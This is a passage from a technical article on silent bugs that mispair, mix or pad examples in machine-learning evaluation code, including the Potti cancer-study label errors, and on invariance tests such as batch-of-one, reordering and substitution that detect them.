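Some activations must be the same in two different prompts. In a decoder-only model, the activation at "The" cannot depend on the landmark that follows, so patching its activation from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum prompt must change nothing. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on models that process the image before the text. When they changed the text but kept the padded length fixed, the activations at the image tokens changed by exactly 0. When they put the text first, the activations changed by up to 155.7, which confirmed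 that the comparison could detect a difference.

In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) apply the same idea to probes. They study why language models ask needless clarifying questions, using pairs of prompts with identical instructions but different lists of items. At the last token of the instruction, both prompts in a pair must have identical activations, so a probe that can tell them apart there must be using information leaked by a bug. They also shuffle the labels as a separate control.

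A researcher can check a store of activations by picking some rows at random, running the model on the text stored with each row, and comparing the new activations with the saved ones. Zhang and colleagues' scrambled file would have failed this check almost immediately. Saving the token numbers as well as the text makes the check more reliable, because a changed setting, such as one for the start marker, can change how the same text becomes tokens. Zavattari and colleagues' program checked that the code for generating text and the code for measuring activations split each prompt into the same tokens. An outside audit noted that this didn't fully confirm that the later run matched the original one, because the program hadn't saved the original token numbers, as it now does.

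Control patches don't replace these checks. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares each matched donor with a donor that follows the same rule but contains different random tokens, and also patches randomly chosen parts of the model. The matched donor must have a larger effect than both controls. If a bug swapped donors between prompts with the same rule, the matched donors would contain unrelated tokens too, so they would do no better than the control donors. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that the patched parts carry only the rule. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) offers another kind of control by training transformers in which researchers already know which parts perform the task.

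### Few public reports of such bugs

Few public reports describe these bugs in enough detail to show which results they affected. The release notes of nnsight, the library that nnterp builds on, include a 2024 entry called "fix batch inputs in unified transformer". pyvene's release notes list a fix for edits to attention heads with "multiple models". Neither entry explains what the code did wrong or whether earlier experiments need repeating. The TransformerLens issue list also includes a fix for the padding side.

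*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field has no standard process for auditing experiments. Critiques and failed replications often appear in forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where other researchers may never find them. The paper proposes a shared platform for such results, but it is a position paper and doesn't measure how many errors go unreported.

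Zavattari and colleagues report that their checks and audits found five bugs in their experiment code, two of which would have produced a false conclusion. In one, the program didn't stop reading a model's reply at the end of its turn, so the next speaker's role became part of the answer and "ACTION: d1" turned into "ACTION: d1user". The program then misread correct actions by the unedited model, which made every edited version look better. The researchers found the bug because the unedited model behaved differently in the evaluation than it had during data collection. After the fix, the unedited model's rate of needless questions was within 8 percentage points of its rate during data collection in all 13 evaluations. They disclose that when they audited this bug, they already knew it had favoured their method.

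## Why do these errors go unnoticed?

Many of the bugs described so far were found because somebody had a second number for comparison. Irpan had written the same model twice, Zhang and colleagues had two programs that should have given the same results, and the user who tested Llama 3.2 knew the published score. Most evaluations produce a number that nobody has computed before, so there is no second number to reveal an error.

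### Valid shapes and no error message

PyTorch raises an error when an operation receives arrays with incompatible shapes. Mispaired outputs pass this check because an array of 500 outputs has the shape (500,) in any order.

A stricter check would need a rule for which values are correct, and no single rule works for every program. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains that the correct result depends on the operation, the data and the context. For example, *torchtest2* flagged the image-and-text model CLIP because its outputs depend on the rest of the batch, but CLIP is designed to compare every image with every text in the batch.

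Hong, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied silent bugs in users' own code in *Investigating and Detecting Silent Bugs in PyTorch Programs*. They collected 14,523 solved posts from PyTorch's forum, used a chatbot to discard irrelevant ones, and read the rest, which left 365 silent bugs. Two of their 16 categories of cause are relevant here. In 20 posts, the program passed data with the wrong dimensions to the model or the loss function. In 27, the evaluation step was faulty, for instance because the programmer hadn't switched the model to evaluation mode. Together these make up 13% of the sample, but that is only a rough guide to how many bugs mix or mispair examples, since the second category also includes mistakes that mainly waste memory.

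The sample also leaves out every bug that nobody noticed. About 80% of the bugs in it caused abnormal outputs, such as a loss that stopped falling or turned into NaN. A bug that takes one point off an accuracy score would rarely lead anyone to write a forum post.

Even a visible symptom may not lead the developer to the cause. Hong and colleagues found no simple match between symptoms and causes, and they describe how a developer can blame the wrong one. If a program doesn't reset its gradients between training steps, cleaning up the dataset may still improve the results, so the developer concludes that the data was the problem. General bug-finding tools don't help much either. Amazon's CodeGuru found only 2 of the 129 faulty code snippets in Hong and colleagues' test.

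Some silent bugs are in the library, where users are even less likely to look. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) identified 77 reproducible silent bugs among 1,168 reported TensorFlow issues.

### Training can hide the mixing

In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2019) describes programmers who mix examples across the batch by reshaping an array when they should transpose it. He writes that the network "will typically still train okay" because it learns to ignore the data from the other examples.

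A small model shows how this happens. Suppose it receives a number $x$ from its own example and a number $u$ from a random neighbour, and has to predict $x$. Both numbers have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent. If the model predicts $w_1 x + w_2 u$, its mean squared error is

$$(1 - w_1)^2 + w_2^2.$$

Training reduces this error by moving $w_1$ towards 1 and $w_2$ towards 0. The faulty line is still in the code, but the neighbour's number hardly affects the output any more.

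The model can do this only if it receives the two numbers separately. If the code adds them together first, the best prediction is half the sum, which gives an error of 0.5. Always predicting 0 gives an error of 1, so the training curve would still improve substantially.

A model also can't learn to ignore a bug that is only in the evaluation code. If someone downloads a trained language model and mixes examples during testing, the mixing has its full effect on the outputs, so it should be easier to notice than mixing that was also present in training.

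Common training checks miss mixing between examples because the loss still falls. *torchtest2* reports an experiment that added a step partway through each of 94 models to mix the examples. Running one training step and checking for a finite loss caught none of these bugs. Checking whether the model could learn a single batch also caught none. Monitoring the loss, gradients and weights over 100 steps caught 1%.

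### A small drop in accuracy looks like noise

Suppose a share $q$ of the examples is misaligned. Let $a$ be the model's true accuracy and $c$ the share of outputs that would match a randomly chosen label. The expected accuracy is then

$$(1-q)\,a + q\,c.$$

The first term covers the examples that keep their own labels, and the second covers the rest. The drop from the true accuracy is $q(a-c)$.

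If the true accuracy $a$ is 0.80 and there are four equally common classes, $c$ is 0.25. The standard error, which measures how much accuracy typically varies between random samples of $n$ test examples, is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. That is about 0.018 for 500 examples and 0.006 for 5,000.

| Share misaligned | Expected accuracy | Drop | Drop in standard errors, 500 examples | Drop in standard errors, 5,000 examples |
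|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.789 | 0.011 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 0.773 | 0.028 | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| 10% | 0.745 | 0.055 | 3.1 | 9.7 |
| 50% | 0.525 | 0.275 | 15.4 | 48.6 |

With 500 examples, misaligning 2% of them lowers the measured accuracy by less than one standard error. Misaligning 10% lowers it by about three, to 0.745, which would look suspicious to a researcher who knew that the accuracy should be 0.80. But the researcher is usually running the evaluation to find out the accuracy, and 0.745 is just as believable as 0.80. A larger test set doesn't solve this problem, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong accuracy more precise.

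Comparisons between models can look sensible too. If a second model has a true accuracy of 0.70 and the same 10% of examples are misaligned, the two models score 0.745 and 0.655. The better model still scores higher, and the gap shrinks only from 0.10 to 0.09.

The drop is even smaller when one class is much more common than the others. Suppose 90% of the labels are negative, and a model with an accuracy of 0.90 also predicts negative 90% of the time. Pairing predictions with labels at random then gives an accuracy of 0.82, so misaligning a tenth of the examples lowers the accuracy by only 0.008, which is less than the standard error of 0.013 for 500 examples.

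### Sorted data hides shifts

The formula assumes that a misaligned example gets a random label. In a sorted dataset, a shifted label usually comes from the same class, so the effect is much smaller.

Suppose a test set has ten classes of 100 images each, stored in class order. The code shifts all the labels one place forward and moves the last label to the front. Only the first image of each class now has the wrong label, so 10 of the 1,000 labels are wrong and a perfect model would score 0.99. If the images were in random order, the same shift would mislabel about 900 of them, and a perfect model would score about 0.10.

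Every image in the sorted set still has another image's record, even though 990 of the labels happen to be right. If the records include file names, a researcher who tries to open the images the model got wrong will see different images. Most will show the expected class, so they won't look out of place. Saved activations would also be paired with the wrong images, and a probe for anything that varies within a class would fail.

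Sorting can also hide errors inside a batch. With a batch size of 50, each batch in this dataset contains only one class, so the code could scramble the outputs within every batch without changing the accuracy. Shuffling the images and labels together before the evaluation would make both errors obvious.

### Trial runs that remove the trigger

Programmers often debug with one example because it is fast and easy to follow. This hides errors that come from mixing, reordering or padding examples. The Llama 3.2 evaluation, for instance, gave normal scores at a batch size of 1. Several examples of equal length would also have hidden its bug, because they don't need padding.

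A bug that *torchtest2* found in GCViT, an image model in the timm library, disappears when there is only one image. The model divides each image into windows and combines each window with information about the whole image. The code had to repeat this information once per window, but it used `repeat`, which cycles through the images, when it needed `repeat_interleave`, which finishes one image before starting the next. With two images, A and B, and two windows each, the result is:

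| Window | Information it needs | Information it gets |
|---|---|---|
| A, first | A | A |
| A, second | A | B |
| B, first | B | A |
| B, second | B | B |

With one image, both functions assign A to every window. In a batch of four, the logits, whose average size was 0.21, differed by up to 0.01 from those of single runs. The model still runs and learns, and the loss and accuracy curves don't show the error.

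Reading a few outputs by hand can also miss an error. If request 300 fails and the code drops its output but keeps its label, the first 299 pairs are still correct, so checking the top of the file won't reveal the problem. Choosing examples at random is better, but if 2% are misaligned, a sample of 20 has only a 33% chance of including one.

### Expectations decide which results get checked

A low score is easy to attribute to a weak model, and researchers can mistake a probe's chance-level accuracy for a real null result. A high score looks like success. None of these results gives researchers an obvious reason to examine the code.

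Researchers who check only disappointing results will remove bugs that hurt their own method and keep those that help it. A bug that lowers a competing method's score can survive in the same way. In Zavattari and colleagues' project, the bug that misread the unedited model's answers could have survived like this.

People usually check for errors when they fail to repeat someone else's result, but they may start with their own code. In the slides of *Genomic Signatures*, Baggerly and Coombes (2009) put the question "Did we do something wrong?" next to a plot of a failed replication. They were trying to reproduce a widely cited result in cancer research, and the errors turned out to be in the original work.

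### Shifted genes and reversed labels in cancer research

In 2006, Potti and colleagues published a method for predicting which patients would respond to a chemotherapy drug. From a set of laboratory-grown cancer cell lines, they chose those most sensitive and most resistant to the drug. They then found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups and used them to build a model to classify patients. By August 2009, 212 papers had cited the work.

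Coombes, Wang and Baggerly (2007), in *Microarrays*, reported that the published gene lists were off by one. For example, one list contained the probe set (a group of sensors that measures one gene's activity) 1881_at instead of 1882_at. After correcting the shift, they could match the lists exactly for only three of seven drugs. The original team acknowledged the off-by-one error and blamed a software problem.

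The same shift appeared in a later paper on the drug cisplatin. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines*, worked this out from the published results. The listed genes didn't separate the sensitive cell lines from the resistant ones, but the genes one row below them did. The cisplatin paper hadn't named the cell lines it used, so they grouped the 30 candidates by how similar their gene activity was, which gave one group of ten and one of seven. Removing one poorly fitting cell line from each left nine and six, the numbers in the paper. When they ran the original team's software on these 15, it reproduced the published figure exactly.

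Correcting the shift accounted for 41 of the 45 entries on the cisplatin list. The other four included DNA repair genes, which the paper had singled out as evidence that the method made biological sense. The software hadn't selected any of these four, and two weren't even on the chips used to collect the data.

Baggerly and Coombes also found reversed labels. For pemetrexed, another drug, the cell lines labelled sensitive were resistant and vice versa. A model trained on reversed labels predicts that a drug will work best in the patients it is least likely to help. In the data for doxorubicin, also called adriamycin, the sensitive group included a cell line whose name stands for "adriamycin resistant". When Baggerly and Coombes compared the labels across several papers and data files, they found at least one reversal for every drug with more than one source.

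Accurate predictions don't show that the labels are right. The doxorubicin labels in a 2006 paper were the reverse of those in a 2008 paper, yet both papers reported predictions better than chance. If code reverses the labels in both the training and test data, the accuracy doesn't change.

Corrections did not remove all the errors. The original doxorubicin test set had 122 samples, but only 84 were distinct, and some appeared once as sensitive and once as resistant. The team replaced it with a list of 95 samples, of which 80 were distinct. Six of these still had both labels.

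Baggerly and Coombes blame poor documentation for hiding the errors, and note that people have little intuition about data of this size. A doctor may know that a high value on a single test is a bad sign, but nobody can tell from a list of 50 genes that every entry is one row off.

By 2009, a lung cancer trial was using the cisplatin predictor to help choose between cisplatin and pemetrexed. Baggerly and Coombes warned that the reversed pemetrexed labels could put patients at risk. When they applied the method without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance. Journals later retracted the main papers, and in 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that the research included false data, so the problems weren't all accidental.

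Baggerly and Coombes found that simple slips had caused similar damage in other studies they examined. In one, somebody deleted a single spreadsheet cell and moved the rest of the column up, which mislabelled about a third of the data. In another, three missing files probably shifted most of the sample names by three places. In response, their group now writes most reports as documents that rerun the analysis, uses names such as "sensitive" instead of 0 and 1, and checks for data and annotations that have no explicit identifier to join them.

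## Which invariance tests catch which bugs?

A programmer can test evaluation code without knowing the correct score by running it again on a changed input and comparing the results. For example, the logits for the review "not bad at all" should be the same whether it comes first or third in its batch, so the code has a bug if they differ.

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, credit the idea to Chen, one of their co-authors, and divide a test into four steps. The tester picks an input, deliberately changes it, runs the program on both versions, and checks whether the outputs are related as they would be in a correct program. If they are not, the program has a fault, but a faulty program can still pass if it is wrong in the same way both times.

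Reordering the data was an early test of machine-learning code. Murphy and colleagues included it in a list of six relations, cited in *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers* (Saha and Kanewala, 2019). In *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) shuffled the training examples of a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between classes. Training must satisfy one constraint per example, and the order of the constraints doesn't matter, so the retrained classifier should give the same scores. Together with several other relations, this caught 71% of the bugs they had put into two image classifiers. For a trained model, shuffling the test examples should shuffle the outputs in the same way.

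In the pseudocode below, `run` takes a list of examples and returns one output for each, and `close` means equal up to rounding. `run` should use the evaluation's own code and settings. If the test script switches the model to evaluation mode itself, the test can't catch an evaluation that fails to do so. Running the unchanged batch twice first also helps. If those outputs differ, the model is using random numbers or has kept some state from the first run, and the other comparisons may fail for the same reason.

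### Running each example alone

The batch-of-one test compares an example's output in a batch with its output alone:

$$F(x_1, \dots, x_n)_i = F(x_i)_1 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

```
together = run(batch)
for i in range(n):
    alone = run([batch[i]])
    assert close(together[i], alone[0])
```

Comparing each example's output in a batch with its output when run alone is the most direct check that examples stay separate, and it needs only the ability to run the code. It catches outputs in the wrong order, values that leak between examples and most padding errors. Testing a whole batch of $n$ examples takes $n+1$ runs. To save time, a programmer can run only a few examples alone, but they should include the shortest. The longest example has no padding, so its two outputs can match when the others' don't, as in the Llama 3.2 log.

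Comparing an example's output in a batch with its output alone can't detect an error that is present in both runs. For example, the longer Gemma 4 prompt had the same problematic length in the batch as alone. The test also changes array sizes, which can change the rounding, so it needs a looser tolerance than tests that keep the batch size fixed.

### Changing the order

The reordering test runs the batch in a new order $\pi$ and checks that each output moves with its example:

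$$F(x_{\pi(1)}, \dots, x_{\pi(n)})_k = F(x_1, \dots, x_n)_{\pi(k)} \quad \text{for every } k.$$

```
p = random_order(n)
before = run(batch)
after = run([batch[k] for k in p])
for k in range(n):
    assert close(after[k], before[p[k]])
```

Shuffling a batch and checking that each example keeps the same output takes two runs, whatever the batch size, and works for any kind of input. This test catches errors that depend on an example's place in the batch, but some new orders hide some errors. Suppose the code gives each example the output of the next one in the batch, and gives the last example the output of the first. In the order A, B, C, example A gets $f(B)$, B gets $f(C)$ and C gets $f(A)$. If the new order is B, C, A, each example gets the same wrong output as before, so the test passes. If the new order is B, A, C, example A gets $f(C)$ instead of $f(B)$, so the test fails and reveals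 the bug.

The test misses the shift whenever the new order is a rotation of the old one. This happens for 3 of the 6 possible orders of three examples, 5 of the 120 orders of five, and 8 of the 40,320 orders of eight. With two examples, the test can never catch the shift. Reversing the batch is also risky if the code sorts by length. When a batch runs from longest to shortest, the mistake of applying the sorting order twice doesn't show up in either the batch or its reverse.

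Reordering misses any leak that treats all the examples alike. The mean of the three film reviews' scores is 0.2 in every order, so if the code subtracts the batch mean, each review keeps the same wrong score and the test passes. Batch normalisation in training mode, a softmax over the batch axis and a quantisation scale shared by the whole batch pass for the same reason. The left-padding index error also passes, because the position the code reads depends on the example's own length, how wrong it is depends on the length of the longest example in the batch, and reordering changes neither length.

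### Replacing one example

The substitution test replaces example $j$ with another example, $x'$, and checks that the other outputs stay the same:

$$F(x_1, \dots, x', \dots, x_n)_i = F(x_1, \dots, x_j, \dots, x_n)_i \quad \text{for every } i \neq j.$$

```
before = run(batch)
changed = copy(batch)
changed[j] = other_example
after = run(changed)
for i in range(n):
    if i != j:
        assert close(after[i], before[i])
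```

Testing one replacement takes two runs, and replacing every example in turn takes $n+1$. This test catches the mean subtraction that reordering misses. Replacing "loved it" with the scathing review moves the centred score of "not bad at all" from −0.6 to 1.4. The test also catches shifted outputs, because replacing one example then changes the output in another example's slot.

The replacement should normally have as many tokens as the original. If it is longer, the padding of the whole batch may change, so a failure could come from either the content or the length. A second run with a much longer replacement can test the padding.

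Replacing one example may leave the outputs for the others unchanged even when the examples in a batch affect each other. Suppose a quantised layer uses one scale for the whole batch, and the values of three examples range from 0 to 1, 0 to 2 and 0 to 10. The third example sets the scale at 10/255. Replacing the first with an example that reaches 3 leaves the scale unchanged, so the test passes. Replacing the third with that same example lowers the scale to 3/255, which changes the rounding for the other two. Replacing each example in turn will therefore usually catch this error, but replacing only one may miss it.

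Very small batches can also hide a leak. In a batch of two, batch normalisation in training mode turns any two different values into −1 and 1. If one example has the value 2 and the other changes from 6 to 10, the unchanged example still gets −1. This kind of coincidence is unlikely in a batch of three or more.

### Changing the batch size

Let $E_b(D)_i$ be everything the evaluation records about example $i$ of the dataset $D$ at batch size $b$, including its identifier, output, label and score. The records should be the same at any two batch sizes:

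$$E_b(D)_i = E_{b'}(D)_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

```
small = evaluate(data, batch_size=1)
large = evaluate(data, batch_size=8)
assert ids(small) == ids(large) == ids(data)
for id in ids(data):
    assert close(small[id], large[id])
```

This test includes the loop that divides the dataset into batches and collects the results, which the single-batch tests leave out. It can therefore catch a discarded last batch, or an evaluation that uses an example's position in its batch to look up its label. It requires running the evaluation twice, but a subset of a few dozen examples is often enough.

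Comparing runs with two different batch sizes can miss a bug that drops the last incomplete batch. With 12 examples, batches of four and six both divide the data evenly, so neither run has an incomplete batch to drop. With 10 examples, batches of four and eight both leave the last two examples in an incomplete batch. If the code discards them, the two runs agree, and only a comparison with the full list of identifiers shows that examples are missing. Using a batch size of one for one run and a size that doesn't divide the dataset evenly for the other avoids both problems.

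Comparing only the final scores is much weaker. The two runs could make different mistakes and still arrive at the same accuracy.

### Adding padding to one example

A padding sweep runs one example with more and more filler. If $\text{pad}_k(x)$ is $x$ with $k$ filler tokens added, then

$$F(\text{pad}_k(x))_1 = F(x)_1 \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, K.$$

```
plain = run([x])
for k in range(1, K + 1):
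    padded = run([add_filler(x, k)])
    assert close(padded[0], plain[0])
```

The sweep takes $K+1$ short runs. It catches code that reads the wrong position, leaves the filler unmasked or numbers the positions wrongly. Since the batch holds only one example, a failure can't come from another example's content, and the sweep misses leaks between examples. The Gemma 4 report shows why the sweep should cover many consecutive lengths.

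The programmer has to decide which code adds the filler. If the test script builds the padded row and its mask by hand, it tests the model but not the evaluation's own padding code. Many tokenizers can pad to a chosen length, so one test can cover both.

### Following the gradient

A gradient measures how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. Libraries such as PyTorch compute gradients for training, and a programmer can use the same tools to find out which inputs an output depends on. If the examples are independent, then

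$$\frac{\partial F(x_1, \dots, x_n)_i}{\partial x_j} = 0 \quad \text{for every } j \neq i.$$

```
x = input_vectors(batch)        # with gradients turned on
out = model(x)
total = sum(random_weights * out[i])
total.backward()
for j in range(n):
    if j == i:
        assert any(x.grad[j] != 0)
    else:
        assert all(x.grad[j] == 0)
```

Karpathy recommends this check in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* for finding code that reshapes an array when it should transpose it. His version sums the outputs of example $i$ and checks that only the $i$-th input has a non-zero gradient. The same method can show whether a language model's output at one position depends on later tokens. According to *torchtest2*, Krokotsch proposed a related check in 2020. It leaves one example out of the loss and checks that only that example's input has a zero gradient. This tests whether one input affects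 the other examples' outputs, whereas Karpathy's version starts from one example's output and looks for the inputs that affect it.

Each version needs one forward and one backward pass, plus enough memory to store the intermediate values. If no path connects two examples, the gradient is normally exactly zero, so the programmer doesn't have to choose a tolerance. But the check covers only differentiable code. Token IDs are integers, so for a language model the check has to start from the token embeddings. The check also can't follow an output through text generation, a saved file or the code that matches outputs to labels.

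Adding up the outputs before taking the gradient doesn't work if a classifier returns probabilities. Each example's probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient is zero even for the example's own input. Checking that this gradient isn't zero would reveal the problem. *torchtest2* avoids it in its gradient checks by multiplying each output by a random number before adding.

A zero gradient doesn't prove independence, because it describes only small changes around one set of inputs. Suppose a bug adds $\max(0, u)$ to an example's score, where $u$ is a value from the next example. If $u$ is −1, changing it slightly has no effect, so the gradient is zero. But replacing the next example with one whose $u$ is 3 adds 3 to the score. torchtest2's developer found a similar problem in some object-detection models, whose outputs don't respond to small input changes because the last step discards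 overlapping boxes. The gradients were zero even though the outputs depended on the image. Running the gradient check on several batches lowers the risk of missing a dependence, as does combining it with a substitution test.

### Comparing the six tests

The table assumes a batch of several examples with different lengths and outputs. Its entries follow from the formulas, not from an experiment.

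| Bug | Batch of one | Reordering | Substitution | Changed batch size | Padding sweep | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs shifted by one within the batch | yes | for most orders | yes | yes | no | only inside the model |
| Batch mean subtracted | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Array reshaped instead of transposed | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Wrong token read with left padding | yes | no | if the padded length changes | yes | yes | no |
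| One quantisation scale for the batch | usually | no | if the range changes | usually | if the filler changes the range | often can't run |
| Incomplete last batch dropped | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Labels shuffled separately, with a fixed seed | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Changing the batch size catches the most bugs, and it includes the batch-of-one test when one of the sizes is one. A failure gives little indication of the cause, but the other tests help narrow it down. If substitution fails and reordering passes, the code is probably using a statistic of the whole batch, such as a mean or a maximum. If the batch-of-one test fails while reordering and a same-length substitution both pass, padding is the more likely cause, and a sweep can confirm it.

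The gradient test misses the padding error because the code reads a token from the right example, so the other examples' gradients are still zero. The test often can't run on a quantised layer because the integer routines in many libraries don't support gradients.

None of the six tests catches the shuffled labels. Five never use the labels. The changed-batch-size test uses them but misses the bug because, with a fixed seed, both runs pair each example with the same wrong label.

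Most of these tests need inputs that produce clearly different outputs. If a model gives almost the same output for every input, it will pass them whatever bugs the code has. In *torchtest2*, an untrained MobileNetV3 image model gave logits that differed by only about $10^{-10}$ between images, which hid a softmax over the batch axis. Comparing predicted classes instead of logits can hide errors in the same way.

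### torchtest2 on 294 models

*torchtest2* automates the substitution test. It copies the batch's second example over the first and checks that the outputs for all the other examples stay the same. The replacement comes from the batch, so it is always a valid input, and the test works for token IDs and masks as well as images. The tool also runs 17 other checks, most of them for training errors, and all 18 took a median of one second per model.

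The tool's choice of replacement means it can miss some bugs. If each slot takes the output of the next example and the last slot keeps its own, no other output depends on the first example, so replacing it changes nothing that the tool compares. Copying an example already in the batch also can't widen the range of values in the first layer, so it affects a shared quantisation scale there only if the first example contained the maximum or minimum. The tool also switches the model to evaluation mode, so it can find a layer that uses batch statistics in that mode, but not a script that forgets to switch.

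To measure how much the tool catches, its developer put 17 kinds of bug into 103 models from PyTorch's torchvision, timm, Hugging Face's library and some hand-written code. All were untrained, and many were smaller than usual. The developer compared each broken model with its original and didn't count alarms that the original also triggered. A control that changed nothing produced no new failures in 101 models. The developer then froze the tool and repeated the experiment with 15 of the 17 kinds of bug on 191 models from families not used to develop it.

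Four kinds of bug involve batches or padding. A "failure" below means the tool reported a failure for the broken model but not for the original. The "or warning" columns count any check whose result got worse.

| Bug | 103 models: failure | 103 models: failure or warning | 191 unseen models: failure | 191 unseen models: failure or warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples mixed partway through the model | 65% | 83% | 61% | 86% |
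| Softmax over the batch axis | 81% | 100% | 72% | 98% |
| Batch statistics used in evaluation mode | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Attention mask ignored | 93% | 96% | 84% | 88% |

Not every bug could be added to every model. For instance, only 42 of the first 103 models had batch normalisation. The comparison tools, including one that tries to learn a single batch, caught at most 3% of the bugs of any of these four kinds.

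Across all kinds of bug, torchtest2 caught 78% of 2,561 broken versions of the unseen models. An older library, torchtest, caught 40%, and the 100-step training monitor caught 48%. Most of these bugs, such as a learning rate of zero or a layer that the model never used, had nothing to do with batches, so the 61% in the table is more relevant to mixing between examples than the 78%.

Mixing between examples is harder to detect because its effect can be tiny in an untrained model. In DistilBERT, a small language model, mixing part of the last attention layer changed the other examples' logits by only 0.0000025, below the tool's tolerance. Untouched examples normally get exactly the same output in both runs, so the developer added a warning for any change above a millionth of the outputs' typical size.

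Bugs may be easier to detect in trained models. In 29 models with published weights, torchtest2 flagged 86% of the bugs, compared with 79% in the same models without training. The developer suspects that trained models' outputs vary more from one input to another, but didn't check this. Since most evaluations use trained models, the detection rates for untrained ones may be somewhat lower than those in practice.

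On the other hand, the same person wrote the tool, the bugs and the versions of the tools it was compared with. Publishing the raw results and choosing the unseen models before running anything reduce the risk of bias, but the mix of bugs still affects the score, and the effect can be large. For example, Saha and Kanewala tested 11 relations on a classifier that labels an example according to its nearest neighbours, and caught only 14.8% of 709 faults. An earlier study had caught 19 of 24 injected faults with the same relations. Saha and Kanewala think the earlier study's faults didn't represent the range of mistakes the code could contain.

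False alarms were uncommon. Eleven of the 191 unmodified models failed at least one check in the main run, and only one, LowFormer, failed the substitution check. The cause was rounding, which varied with the other examples in the batch.

### Real bugs in published models

The substitution check found the bug in timm's GCViT, and the developer confirmed it with a batch-of-one test. GCViT's logits changed by up to 0.01, compared with at most 0.0000001 in a comparable model without the bug. Replacing `repeat` with `repeat_interleave` reduced GCViT's difference to 0.0000003.

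Reordering the batch would have caught this bug too. If a batch contains image A and then image B, with two windows each, A's first window gets the information for A and its second gets the information for B. Putting B first swaps what A's two windows get, so A's output changes.

The outputs of three Hugging Face models, YOSO, MRA and CPM-Ant, didn't depend on the attention mask at all, so padding can change their predictions even when the evaluation supplies a correct mask. torchtest2 found this by giving each example another example's mask and checking that at least some output changed. Unlike in an invariance test, the output has to change for the model to pass. The output of a fourth model, FNet, didn't depend on the mask either, but FNet has no attention for the mask to act on.

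### Bugs outside the model

In two collections of real bugs, most were outside the model, where torchtest2 can't detect them. The first collection has 28 reproduced PyTorch problems from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Thirteen of these stop the program with an error, and six are questions rather than bugs. The other nine are the silent bugs mentioned earlier, of which torchtest2 flagged three and can't detect six. The second collection has 18 silent training errors published with TrainCheck, a tool that compares training runs with known good runs. Three of these were errors that torchtest2 could detect. The developer reproduced two of them, and torchtest2 gave a warning for both.

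None of these six bugs mixed examples, so the two collections don't show how well the substitution check finds bugs that do in practice. GCViT is the study's only confirmed case of a published model that mixed examples by mistake.

Some of the bugs that were out of reach involve how examples are batched or matched. In one bug from the TrainCheck collection, the code that prepares inputs returns only the first item of each batch. A test that changes the batch size would catch this bug if it included that code, because seven examples are lost from a batch of eight but none from a batch of one.

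Another bug, from Stack Overflow, is a broadcasting error in the accuracy calculation. If the code calculates accuracy batch by batch, changing the batch size can expose this bug too, because a perfect model scores 1.0 in batches of one but 0.5 in a batch of four with two examples from each of two classes.

In a third bug, also from Stack Overflow, the code shuffles the inputs and labels independently. If every run repeats the same two shuffles, changing the batch size doesn't reveal the bug. The programmer needs examples whose correct label is obvious from the input, so that a wrong pair is visible in a single run.

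## When is a difference between batched and single runs only rounding?

On a graphics processor, the batch-of-one test usually finds small differences even when the code is correct, so the programmer has to choose a tolerance loose enough to avoid false alarms but tight enough to detect small leaks.

### Why the batch size changes the rounding

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a format keeps three digits and the numbers to add are 1230, 4 and 4. Adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1230 plus 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240.

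*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives a more extreme case. In ordinary computer arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ is 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ is 0.1.

The article explains that the order of addition depends on the batch size because of how a kernel, a routine that runs on a graphics processor, divides work among the processor's cores. A large batch has enough rows to keep every core busy, so each core can add up a whole row. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each row's sum among several cores and then adds the partial sums. With the three numbers above, a single core gets 1230. If one core takes the 1230 and another adds the two fours, the total is 1240.

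People often blame such differences on cores that finish in an unpredictable order. But Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time. A language model normally uses no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. Changing the batch size does change the result. In another demonstration, the first row of a product of two large matrices differed by up to 1,669 depending on whether the code multiplied that row alone or with 2,047 others. (The numbers there are unusually bad for rounding, because each sum has thousands of terms of up to a million that mostly cancel.)

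Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, describe a kernel in which the batch size sets the number of partial sums. For long inputs, the code divides 528 by eight times the batch size and rounds up, which gives 17 partial sums in a batch of four and 9 in a batch of eight. They examined 83 published kernels that AI agents had written, and in 19 of them an example's output depended on the batch it was in. Developers usually test such kernels only for speed and for approximate agreement with a reference, which doesn't catch this dependence.

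The number of rows in the batch affects how the kernel adds up an example's values, but the values in the other rows don't enter the sum, so this kind of dependence is not cross-example leakage. On a busy server the number of rows varies with traffic, so a user who sends the same prompt twice may get two different answers.

### How large the differences usually are

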